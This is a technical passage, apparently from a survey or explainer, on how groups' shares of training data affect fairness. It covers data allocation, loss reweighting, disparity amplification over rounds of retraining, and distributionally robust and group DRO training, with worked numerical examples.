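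The average error hardly changed between such extremes, although each group's error could change considerably. A developer who looks only at the average would see little reason to prefer one split to another. For the same reason, a utilitarian may be able to help the worse-served group while raising the average error very little.

The fitted constants varied widely. In the air-or-land task, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own images, with p close to 0.5. For predicting book ratings, course certificates and incomes, p was between about 0.02 and 0.21, and the total amount of data mattered more. If both groups had such a small p, a 10% minority would make up at most 14% of the data under the allocation rule. But p often differed between the two groups, which violates the rule's assumption that it is the same for both.

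The researchers also checked whether a small pilot sample could guide later data collection. They fitted the scaling model to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then chose the split with the lowest predicted error for the worse-served genre. Over ten trials, this gave the worse-served genre a lower average error than splitting by head count or equally did, without raising the overall error. But the recommendations were unstable. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

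In one test on skin images from several studies, extra data made results worse. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed benign lesions. On images from the other studies, leaving SONIC out raised the chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905. The scaling model cannot account for this, because each of its terms falls or stays the same as data are added. It leaves out the possibility that training on one group's examples makes the model worse for another group.

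### When different groups share one model

Fallah and colleagues study the information effect in groups that do conflict. Welfare weights of λ and 1 − λ for the two groups determine a target model on the frontier. The planner then has to estimate that model from n_1 examples of the first group and n_2 of the second, and these sample sizes determine how close the estimate can get to the target.

Suppose the planner already knows how each group's features vary, and the groups have similar features and equally noisy labels. The expected loss from estimation is then roughly proportional to

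λ² / n_1 + (1 − λ)² / n_2

For a fixed sample size, this is lowest when the first group's share equals λ. So a utilitarian who gives a 10% minority a weight of 0.1 should collect 10% of the data from it, not 25%.

The two rules differ because they describe different parts of a model. Noise in the minority's labels moves a shared estimate only in proportion to the minority's weight, and the resulting loss is smaller still because it depends on the square of that movement. In Rolf and colleagues' first term, the minority gets the full error from its own small sample. Head count is therefore a reasonable guide for estimating what the groups share, but it gives a minority too little data to estimate what is specific to it.

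#### When equal numbers are best

The calculation changes if the planner must also learn how each group's features vary. Suppose the model multiplies one feature by a coefficient, and the right coefficient is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. A wrong coefficient causes more error in a group where the feature varies more, so the best compromise depends on that variation. If the feature varies equally in both groups, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a coefficient of 0.1. If the minority's mean squared feature value is 20% too high in the sample, the estimated coefficient rises to 0.118. This sampling error would do no harm if both groups had the same right coefficient.

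Fallah and colleagues show that this extra loss grows with the square of the difference between the groups' coefficients. If the features have similar tails, their bound on the loss is proportional to 1 / n_1 + 1 / n_2, which is lowest when the groups supply equal numbers of samples. A planner facing very different groups should therefore move toward a balanced sample, even with unequal welfare weights. In simulations, the best sample share moved from near λ toward one half as the groups' coefficients grew further apart. The theory is based on worst-case bounds that match only up to constant factors, so it gives the direction of the adjustment more reliably than the exact split.

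#### Who bears the estimation error

A small error in the shared model can move losses from one group to another. Suppose the target in the running example is θ = 0.1, but a finite sample gives θ = 0.08. The minority's loss rises from 0.81 to 0.846, and the majority's falls from 0.01 to 0.006. The planner's weighted sum rises by only 0.0004, about a ninetieth of the increase in the minority's loss. With θ = 0.12, the sum rises by the same amount, but the minority's loss falls and the majority's rises.

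This happens because the groups' weighted gradients cancel at the target model, so a small error barely changes the weighted sum of losses but changes each group's own loss in proportion to the error. Fallah and colleagues prove for a simple case that, with large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of doing better than under the target model. The two groups cannot both do better, because the target model already minimizes the weighted sum.

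Even when groups supply equal amounts of data, errors in the estimated model can affect one group more than another. An error of 0.1 in a coefficient adds 6.25 times as much squared error in a group where the feature has a standard deviation of 2.5 as in one where it is 1. In a simulation with those standard deviations and 30 examples from each group, estimation error increased the prediction error more for the group with the more variable feature. When the feature was equally variable in both groups but they supplied 50 and 30 examples, prediction error rose by about the same amount in each, because both groups' predictions relied on the same imperfect estimate.

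### When a small share does no harm

Some very unequal datasets produce good results for every group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that can rely on a misleading clue. In one standard test, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. Using a theoretical model with four combinations of label and clue, the researchers calculated the average accuracy across the four, weighted equally, for a grid of 117,649 training mixes. The balanced mix had an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes had at least 0.918.

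Two mixes of photographs show why a group's share of the data does not alone determine its results. In both, half the photographs are of waterbirds, and waterbirds on land make up 5% of the data.

| Training mix | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Background matches bird | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

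In the first mix, the background does not help predict the type of bird. The best classifier ignores it and is equally accurate for all four combinations. In the second, the background correctly indicates the type of bird in 90% of the photographs, so the best classifier uses it and is less accurate for waterbirds on land. This comparison assumes enough data to find the best classifier for each mix, so it isolates the weighting effect. With only a few photographs of each kind, the information effect could still reduce accuracy.

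#### Latent separation

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured how much a group's share of the data affects its accuracy in fine-tuning (further training of a network already trained on other data). They used colored handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each attribute, such as age or the source of an image, they made 11 training sets of the same size, with one group supplying 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They fitted a straight line relating each group's accuracy to its share.

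In the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as a group goes from none of the data to all of it. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

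Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data: rarity in the original training data, poor performance by the original model, and an unusual mix of labels. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but increasing their share in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's loss on them.

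Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer calculates the answer from that list. If two groups with the same label have similar representations, the last layer can learn about one group from the other's examples. If their representations differ, the last layer needs examples from both groups.

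The researchers measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Suppose this distance is at most ε for each label, and two last layers come from training sets with different group shares. Then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

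For a given label, a last layer's accuracy on one group differs by at most ε from its accuracy on everyone with that label. Applying this to both last layers gives a bound of 2ε. The argument works only if accuracy is averaged over labels in the same way for each group, as it is in the balanced accuracy used in the experiments.

The bound guarantees low sensitivity when representations are similar, but it doesn't show that different representations cause high sensitivity. It can also be loose. In the digit experiment, which involved telling odd numbers from even, the distance between the representations of digits over 5 and under 5 was 0.17, so the bound allows a change of at least 34 percentage points.

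Separation predicted sensitivity whether the researchers retrained only the last layer, fine-tuned the whole network or trained from scratch. In two large chest X-ray models, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.95. Balancing the data by imaging procedure or view raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The evidence that separation causes sensitivity is weaker. Penalizing separation during the original training reduced separation by about 13% and lowered the slope only very slightly, from 0.01 to 0.00.

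All these tasks had two possible answers, and the researchers leave data mixtures for general language models to future work. Broad categories can also hide effects, because a model's results may depend on the share of one ethnic group among non-white patients even when they don't depend on the overall share of non-white patients. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the findings to justify not collecting data from marginalized groups.

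### Why loss weights can stop working

A developer who cannot collect more data from a minority can give its losses more weight instead, but this makes the estimate less precise. For a class of convex losses with a penalty on large parameters, *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) bounds the loss from estimation by a constant times the sum λ² / n_1 + (1 − λ)² / n_0, where λ is the minority's weight and n_1 and n_0 are the minority and majority sample sizes. With 100 minority and 900 majority examples, raising the minority's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this sum from 0.0010 to 0.0028. With 500 examples from each group and equal weights, the sum is 0.0010.

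Rolf and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Importance weighting and group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, helped most when one group had a very small share of the data. Even then, a better split of the data helped more. For book ratings, importance weighting increased the error.

In a large neural network, giving some examples more weight may have no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs and gave one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the weights and the classifications. The effect also faded in BERT, a language model from 2018, but only after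 more than 100 passes, compared with the usual three or four.

The weights matter at the end of training only if lowering one example's loss means raising another's. A network that can classify every training example correctly can bring all the losses close to zero at once, so any weighted sum of them is also close to zero.

Many different networks can fit the data this well, and the weights might still influence which one training finds. The usual loss prevents even that in the long run. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the wrong one. When m is large, the negative-logarithm loss is approximately e^−m. Multiplying it by 256 gives

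256 × e^−m = e^−(m − 5.5)

The weight is therefore equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed shift matters less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the weights change only how fast training approaches its final boundary. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The final boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so adding copies of an example does not move it.

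Wang and colleagues restored the effect of the weights by changing the loss. If the loss falls in inverse proportion to the margin, multiplying the loss by 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. In their experiments, test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters also restored some of the effect, probably because it stops the margins from growing without limit. But how much it restores depends on the size of the penalty, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

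When a network is trained on the plain average loss, a group with a small share of the data can also get worse results because training stops early, even if longer training would have removed the disadvantage. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the plain average loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the simplified model they use to explain this, both methods eventually reach the same result.

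A group's share of the data still matters even when the effect of weighting fades during training. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog photographs instead of reducing their weight, the final network classified more images as the larger class. Reweighting the remaining photographs did not correct this. The removed photographs contained information about where the boundary between the classes should lie, and multiplying the losses of the others could not replace it.

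### Conflicting answers to the same prompt

A network can be unable to fit every example in preference data because people disagree about the same comparison. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and nine prefer A while one prefers B. A standard reward model makes one prediction for all ten, so its average loss is lowest when it predicts that A wins 90% of the time. That minimum loss is about 0.33, and a larger network or longer training cannot reduce it.

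The weights then have a permanent effect. If the developer multiplies the tenth person's loss by nine, the best prediction changes from 90% to 50%. Similarly, Xu and colleagues prove that the weights determine a linear classifier's solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate. Real preference data contains this kind of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets, including MultiPref, that contain several people's conflicting judgments of the same comparisons.

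Loss weights may have little effect even when separate examples conflict. Byrd and Lipton reversed the labels of 5% of the photographs in each class, but the weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize each mislabeled photograph. If only one judge rates each prompt in a preference dataset, a large reward model could in principle memorize each choice in the same way. The developer could avoid this by stopping training early or by using a model too simple to fit all the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the best loss weights for one such simple model, in which the developer retrains only a network's last layer.

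A majority vote on each pair before training removes the conflict, but it also discards the label of the person who preferred B, and no reweighting can restore it. Giving the reward model each judge's identity as an input would remove the conflict and keep that label.

### Conditions under which share matters

A smaller share is likely to give a group worse results if at least one of these conditions holds:

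- The group needs a different output from other groups, and the model cannot tell from the input which output to give.
- The group has few examples, and other people's examples do not supply the missing information.
- The network represents the group's inputs differently from other inputs with the same right answer.
- A shortcut that works for most of the training data gives wrong answers for the group.

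## How can a minority group's error grow as a model is retrained on its users' data?

A minority group's error can grow if users leave when the model serves them badly and the developer retrains it on data from those who stay. The group then supplies a smaller share of the data, so the next model fits the group less well and more of its members leave. This happens over rounds of deployment and retraining, not within a single training run, where the group's share of the data is fixed.

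Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, introduced two terms for this problem. Representation disparity is low average loss together with high loss for a group with a small share of the data. Disparity amplification is the growth of that gap over rounds of retraining. They show that ERM can amplify small, accidental differences between groups, even when the first model serves them equally well.

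### Users who stay and users who leave

In their model, each round begins when the developer fits a model to data from the current users. The users then experience some loss and decide whether to stay. The retention function ν gives the fraction of a group that stays, which falls as the group risk R_g rises. A fixed number of newcomers, b_g, also joins each group in every round:

users next round = ν(R_g) × users this round + b_g

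Each user supplies one example, so a group's data share α_g is its number of users divided by the total. The next model minimizes average loss with the groups weighted by their new shares, which changes each group's risk and therefore how many people leave.

At a fixed point, group sizes stay the same each round because newcomers replace the people who leave. A group's size is then b_g / (1 − ν(R_g)), so modest differences in retention have large effects on size. With 100 newcomers a round, a group levels off at 333 users if 70% stay each time, and at 667 if 85% stay.

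A fixed point is stable if group sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if they move further away. Real group sizes always fluctuate, so even a fair fixed point will not last if it is unstable.

### How a small surplus grows

Hashimoto and colleagues use an example with two groups, one that wants the output −1 and one that wants 1. Suppose each has 1,000 users. Under squared loss, the best single output is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If retention is e^−loss, about 368 people in each group stay and 632 newcomers bring each group back to 1,000, so the equal split is a fair fixed point.

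Now suppose one group has 1,010 users and the other 990. The output moves to 0.01 in the direction of the larger group, whose loss falls to 0.98 while the other group's rises to 1.02. Retention is then 37.5% in the larger group and 36.1% in the smaller one, so they start the next round with about 1,011 and 989 users. The surplus has grown by about 10%, and it grows at about the same rate in the following rounds. The table starts from a larger surplus to show the later stages sooner.

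| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's data share | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 900 | 45% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1,364 | 813 | 37% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2,325 | 707 | 23% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 4,982 | 663 | 12% | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The smaller group never disappears, because 632 newcomers keep arriving. But by round 30, fewer than 5% of its members stay for another round, while almost everyone in the larger group does. The smaller group's share of the data therefore keeps falling toward zero.

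The general condition for instability compares how strongly the groups' losses depend on their shares with how strongly the newcomers pull group sizes back. For K groups of equal size with the same loss R, the fixed point is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ > K × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

Here G lists the gradient of each group's risk, H is the second derivative of the average loss, and ν′ is the rate at which retention changes with loss. The matrix G H⁻¹ Gᵀ describes how changing the groups' shares affects each group's loss, and its largest eigenvalue measures the strongest such effect.

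In the example, the gradients are 2 and −2 and the second derivative is 2, so the largest eigenvalue is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. (The paper prints the second derivative as 1/2, but its result is also 4.) The right-hand side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger than 3.4, the fair fixed point is unstable.

The same quantities give the growth of a small surplus per round:

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| × largest eigenvalue / K = 0.368 + 0.368 × 4 / 2 = 1.10

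The first term is the part of the surplus that remains because users stay. The second comes from the model's shift toward the larger group, which raises that group's retention and lowers the smaller group's.

The loop can stop when people leave more readily. If retention is e^(−2 × loss), then at the fair fixed point only 135 of every 1,000 users stay. Newcomers then supply most of the data, and because equal numbers join from each group, one group's small surplus shrinks by about a third each round.

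With absolute loss, no retention function can make the fair point stable, because the output jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

### Protecting groups without labels

A developer who knew every user's group could give a shrinking group more weight. But developers of speech and text services often lack this information, or don't know in advance which groups need protection. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst average loss over a set of reweightings of the data.

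Their version limits the reweightings by chi-square divergence. Each example i has a nonnegative weight v_i, and the weights average 1. The divergence is the average of (v_i − 1)², so it is zero when all the weights are equal. The developer sets a limit r, and the DRO objective is the highest weighted average loss among weightings with a divergence of at most r.

Suppose an unlabeled group supplies 10% of the examples. Giving each of its examples a weight of 10 and all others a weight of zero makes the weighted average equal to the group's risk. If r is large enough to permit these weights, the DRO objective is at least as high as that risk. The developer can therefore bound the risk of every group with at least 10% of the data without knowing who belongs to which group.

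Hashimoto and colleagues guarantee this with r = (1/α_g − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group. A smaller limit of 1/α_g − 1, or 9, is enough, because that is the divergence of the weights just described. In the earlier example with data shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and preferred values of 0 and 1, DRO with r = 9 minimizes the larger of the two losses, so it chooses θ = 0.5, while ERM chooses θ = 0.1.

The guarantee can be loose. If most members of a group have low losses but a few have very high ones, DRO may concentrate on those few even though the group as a whole is well served.

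In practice, the developer can choose a threshold and minimize the average squared amount by which losses exceed it. Losses below the threshold then have no effect. This requires only a small change to ordinary training.

Limiting each group's risk can also keep its data share from collapsing over many rounds. Suppose a group makes up 20% of newcomers, and every group keeps less than 90% of its users each round. Under Hashimoto and colleagues' conditions, the group's share stays above 10% if at least 80% of its members stay each round. To check this, the developer needs to know how retention depends on loss, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

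### The simulation and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested DRO on a simulated classification task with two groups. One straight line classifies both groups accurately, but the best line for either group alone classifies only half of the other group correctly. In each round, the share of a group's users who stay equals the model's accuracy on that group, and 1,000 new users join each group.

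Models trained with empirical risk minimization started with similarly high accuracy for both groups. Random differences in accuracy then made one group slightly smaller, so the next model favored the larger group. In most runs, the minority group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With distributionally robust optimization, it stayed at about 80%.

Their second test used autocomplete systems that suggest the next word. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mix, they trained one set of models with ERM and another with DRO, which gave ten systems.

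Workers on Mechanical Turk each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect, and treated the fraction who said yes as the retention rate. They estimated how satisfaction and retention vary with the mix of tweets, and used the estimates to simulate repeated retraining.

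In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell only slightly. If retention stayed at these levels, the minority's long-run size would double, because the share of members leaving each round would halve.

The responses are evidence that the mix of training data affects how people rate an autocomplete system. They are weaker evidence of disparity amplification, because no user's departure changed the data used to train a later model. The researchers assigned dialects to workers, so someone who typed tweets in African-American English did not necessarily speak it. Saying yes to a hypothetical question about using a product is also different from continuing to use it. The satisfaction score is ambiguous because the paper describes the question behind it in one place as about the suggestions and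 in another as about how happy workers were with the paid task.

One result also casts doubt on using loss to measure harm. Under DRO, the minority group was unexpectedly more satisfied than the majority. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, but the training loss does not reflect this preference.

### When high loss means a bad label

DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses, but a loss can be high because the label is wrong as well as because the model serves a user poorly. Suppose 1% of the examples have wrong labels and higher losses than all the others. DRO can give these examples about 90% of the total weight with r = 81, and about 31% with r = 9.

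In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that such examples caused serious problems in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, chi-square DRO had lower accuracy than ERM and varied widely during training. After they removed 1,000 high-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set, DRO became stable and accurate. Reversing 20% of the remaining labels made DRO unstable again but lowered ERM's accuracy only slightly.

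Their remedy, DORO, leaves out the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group on COMPAS, celebrity photographs, and online comments.

| Dataset | ERM | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Photographs | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Comments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

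DORO's advantage over chi-square DRO is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only on COMPAS. On the photographs, DRO greatly helped the worst-served group but reduced average accuracy from 95% to 84%.

Ignoring the highest losses can also remove the people the method is meant to protect. The smallest group in the photographs makes up about 0.8% of the data, and the best fraction to ignore was about 0.5%. The training method needs no group labels, but the reported results depend on them because the researchers used them to choose the best version of each model and found no satisfactory way to do this without them.

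*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposes another way to distinguish neglected groups from noise. A second model learns to predict the main model's errors from each example's features and label, and gives more weight to examples where it predicts errors. Random labeling mistakes are harder to predict, so they should get less weight. On three datasets, this method improved results for the worst-served group more than DRO did, but like DRO, it worked less well when labels were noisy.

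### Conditions for the loop

The retention model applies only if people can leave, as users of a speech recognizer can. Defendants cannot opt out of a risk score, so those who are dissatisfied stay in the data. Courts may still retrain the score on new cases, and its errors may affect those cases.

People may also leave for reasons other than prediction error. A loan applicant may give up after a rejection, even if the lender correctly predicted a default. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that common fairness rules can then fail to prevent the loop or even make it worse. If people do leave because of errors, equalizing approval rates or false positive rates still lets one group's retention fall below the other's. Equalizing the groups' losses keeps their sizes in the same ratio as their numbers of newcomers,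 provided both groups respond to loss in the same way.

The same researchers find that once a group's share starts to change, it keeps changing in the same direction, provided that a group's retention rises when its share rises. They call this assumption monotonicity. Real products may not meet it, and the researchers leave measuring how users actually behave to future work.

The loop also requires a model whose errors depend on the groups' shares. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model that can fit each input separately and has unlimited data. Under squared loss, changing how often inputs appear does not change the best prediction for each one, as long as every input still appears. If a speech recognizer can tell accents apart and has ample capacity and data, losing some speakers of one accent need not make it less accurate for those who remain.

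Finally, the model assumes that the developer trains only on current users' data. If the developer keeps older data, a group's share of the training set falls more slowly than its share of users.

### Which groups remain in the long run?

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) study user populations without a steady supply of newcomers. Groups with above-average accuracy grow and the others shrink. If the developer always deploys the most accurate available classifier, every stable outcome leaves only one group.

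The proof uses the fact that each fixed classifier's overall accuracy is linear in the groups' shares of the data. The best available accuracy is the maximum over these classifiers, so it is convex in the shares and peaks where one group supplies all the data. Changes in group size push the population toward such a peak. Several groups can coexist at other points, but any small disturbance starts to drive one of them out.

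Coexistence between groups can be stable when training is less than ideal. Developers usually minimize a smooth substitute for the number of errors, and the distortions this introduces in different groups can cancel out. Memorizing noisy labels can have a similar effect. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a network on handwritten digits, some of them mislabeled, with one group supplying mostly odd digits and the other mostly even ones. The only equilibrium was stable and included both groups.

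They also propose a correction that reverses the drift. A developer who wants two groups to have equal shares, when one has fallen to 40%, should train as if that group had 60%. This stabilized a simulated population in which one group supplied photographs and the other their mirror images. But the developer needs to know each group's share and choose a target.

#### Moving to another service

Users who leave one service may find another that works better for them. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who divide their time among several services, each of which retrains on its own users' data. In the example with outputs −1 and 1, two services could specialize, one for each group, and both groups would have zero loss.

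In their model, the sum of everyone's losses, weighted by fixed population shares, never rises, and the arrangement that minimizes it can be stable. The weights do not depend on how well a service treats a group, because someone who changes services still counts in the sum.

But users and services can also settle on an arrangement that serves a small group badly. To adapt one of their examples, suppose one group with 45% of the population wants 0, another with 45% wants 1, and a third with 10% wants 5. With two services, the best arrangement gives the large groups 0.5 and the small group 5. The average loss is 0.225, and the small group's loss is zero. In another stable arrangement, one service gives the first group 0, and the other gives the second and third groups about 1.73. The average loss is then 1.31 and the small group's loss is 10.7, but no group would do better by switching services.

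*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) shows a related problem, where services that learn only from their own users can overspecialize and work poorly for everyone else. It proposes that services query each other's models to learn about users they don't have.

### Evidence from recommender systems and language models

This loop is likely in recommender systems, because platforms routinely retrain them on their users' behavior. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) use a mathematical model to analyze a "sampling feedback loop", in which users who get poor recommendations use a platform less, so the data becomes less representative.

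In a simulation from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users who receive no recommendations leave, and one of two groups ends up making up 8.9% of the platform's users. The people who stay are also unusual within their groups, because only those most interested in the content receive recommendations. Giving more weight to the smaller group's remaining members would not recover the preferences of those who left.

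*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a year of 167,062 people's conversations with versions of ChatGPT to test whether the diversity of people's ideas falls as developers train new models on updated user data. This evidence comes from real users, but it does not show whether badly served groups leave.

None of these studies followed real users through the whole loop, in which poor results make members of a group leave, their departure reduces the group's share of the training data, and the next model serves the group worse as a result. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that researchers have little access to companies' data and usually observe users for only a short time. On this evidence, disparity amplification is a well-understood possibility, but its size in real products is unknown.

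Preference data from paid raters is probably less exposed to this feedback loop, because the developer decides whom to recruit and pays them whether or not they like the responses. Ratings from a chatbot's users are more exposed, because people who stop using the chatbot also stop rating it.

### Weights that depend on past treatment

In every round of the retention model, ERM still minimizes a sum of group risks weighted by current data shares. But those shares now depend on earlier models. If ν_t is the fraction of a group that stays after round t, the group's size in a later round is

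b_g × (1 + ν_(t−1) + ν_(t−1) × ν_(t−2) + …)

A group that earlier models served badly therefore has less weight when the developer trains the next model. In the table, the smaller group's weight falls from 45% to 12%, even though both groups have the same number of newcomers in every round and nobody's preferences change.

A utilitarian may reasonably give a group less total weight when fewer of its members use a product, but this group shrank because of the earlier models, and counting only current users gives no weight to the people who left. Average loss among current users falls from 0.99 in round 0 to 0.41 in round 30. If the two groups are weighted equally, as the number of newcomers to each suggests they should be, the average rises from 1.01 to 1.59.

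Saig and Rosenfeld prove that average accuracy can rise even if a developer never retrains the model, because the groups with low accuracy shrink. They also point out that equal accuracy among a product's current users may mean only that the groups it served badly have already left.

How much a user's departure matters ethically depends on what the user does next. Leaving does little harm to someone who switches to an equally good product, but it may do a great deal to someone who has to give up voice control because no recognizer can transcribe their speech. ERM counts neither loss, because people who leave supply no more data, so a utilitarian planner would need a separate estimate of how much leaving harms them.

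A planner who looks ahead would also consider how today's model affects who uses tomorrow's. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness measures can improve a platform's overall performance in the long run, partly by keeping users who would otherwise leave. ERM minimizes average loss only for the current round, so it can select a model that lowers that loss slightly but drives away users whom a better compromise would have kept.

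Fixed weights would break the loop in the example with outputs −1 and 1. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight in every round, whatever their current sizes, the output stays at 0. Both groups then have the same retention and return to 1,000 users each. The developer could base the weights on each group's share of newcomers, but even that share may depend on past treatment, because people who hear that a product works badly for their group may never try it.

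## What changes if training protects the worst-off group instead of the average?

Training that protects the worst-off group gives up some average performance to lower the highest group risk. When losses are convex, the resulting model still minimizes a weighted sum of group risks, but each group's weight depends on how badly it fares instead of its share of the data.

In the running example, the majority wants the output 0, the minority wants 1, and their data shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Under squared loss, ERM gives θ = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. Maximin minimizes the larger of the two losses, which gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for both groups. The average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Among 100 people with the same shares, the loss falls by 0.56 for each of the 10 people in the minority and rises by 0.24 for each of the 90 in the majority, so the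 decreases total 5.6 and the increases total 21.6.

### Group DRO

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced group DRO, the standard way to train a neural network by this rule. Group DRO minimizes the highest of the groups' average losses, which requires a group label for each training example. The trained model can then be used without group labels.

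The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it measures a group's current loss and updates the weight:

new q_g = old q_g × e^(η × loss of group g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The constant η sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats. Suppose that in the running example we start the weights at the data shares, set η to 1, and for simplicity find the best θ after every weight update. The minority's weight goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.45, and approaches 0.5, where the two losses are equal and the weights stop changing.

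Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities, and pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or do neither. In each dataset, a clue that predicts the right answer for most examples is misleading for a small group, such as waterbirds on land. The table shows test accuracy for the worst-off group.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training data | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
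|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual long training, group DRO helped only on the bird dataset. Once a network fits nearly every training example, no group does much worse than the others on the training data, so group DRO has little effect, just as importance weights lose theirs. Stopping training early prevents this. Early stopping didn't help without group DRO, and on the bird dataset ERM's accuracy for the worst-served group fell to 6.7%. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points compared with ordinary ERM.

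A group's size still matters because small groups do worse on new examples than on their training examples. In one bird model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C / √n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. For groups of 100 and 900 examples, the added term is three times as large for the smaller group.

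Later evidence is less favorable. *Contextures* (2025) reports that reweighting and DRO overfit easily, and cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than ERM on most real datasets.

### Maximin as a choice of weights

For convex losses, we can get the group DRO solution from ordinary ERM if we know the right weights. To see why, write the problem as minimizing a ceiling L, subject to R_g ≤ L for every group. At the solution, there are weights λ_g, none negative and adding up to 1, for which

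sum over groups of λ_g × gradient of R_g = 0

When a model minimizes the highest group loss, there are nonnegative weights, adding up to one, for which the weighted gradients of the group losses sum to zero. Groups whose loss is below the highest have a weight of zero. If no such weights existed, a small change in the model could lower the losses of all the worst-off groups at once. A minimum of the weighted sum of group losses satisfies the same condition, and with convex losses any point that satisfies it is a minimum of that sum.

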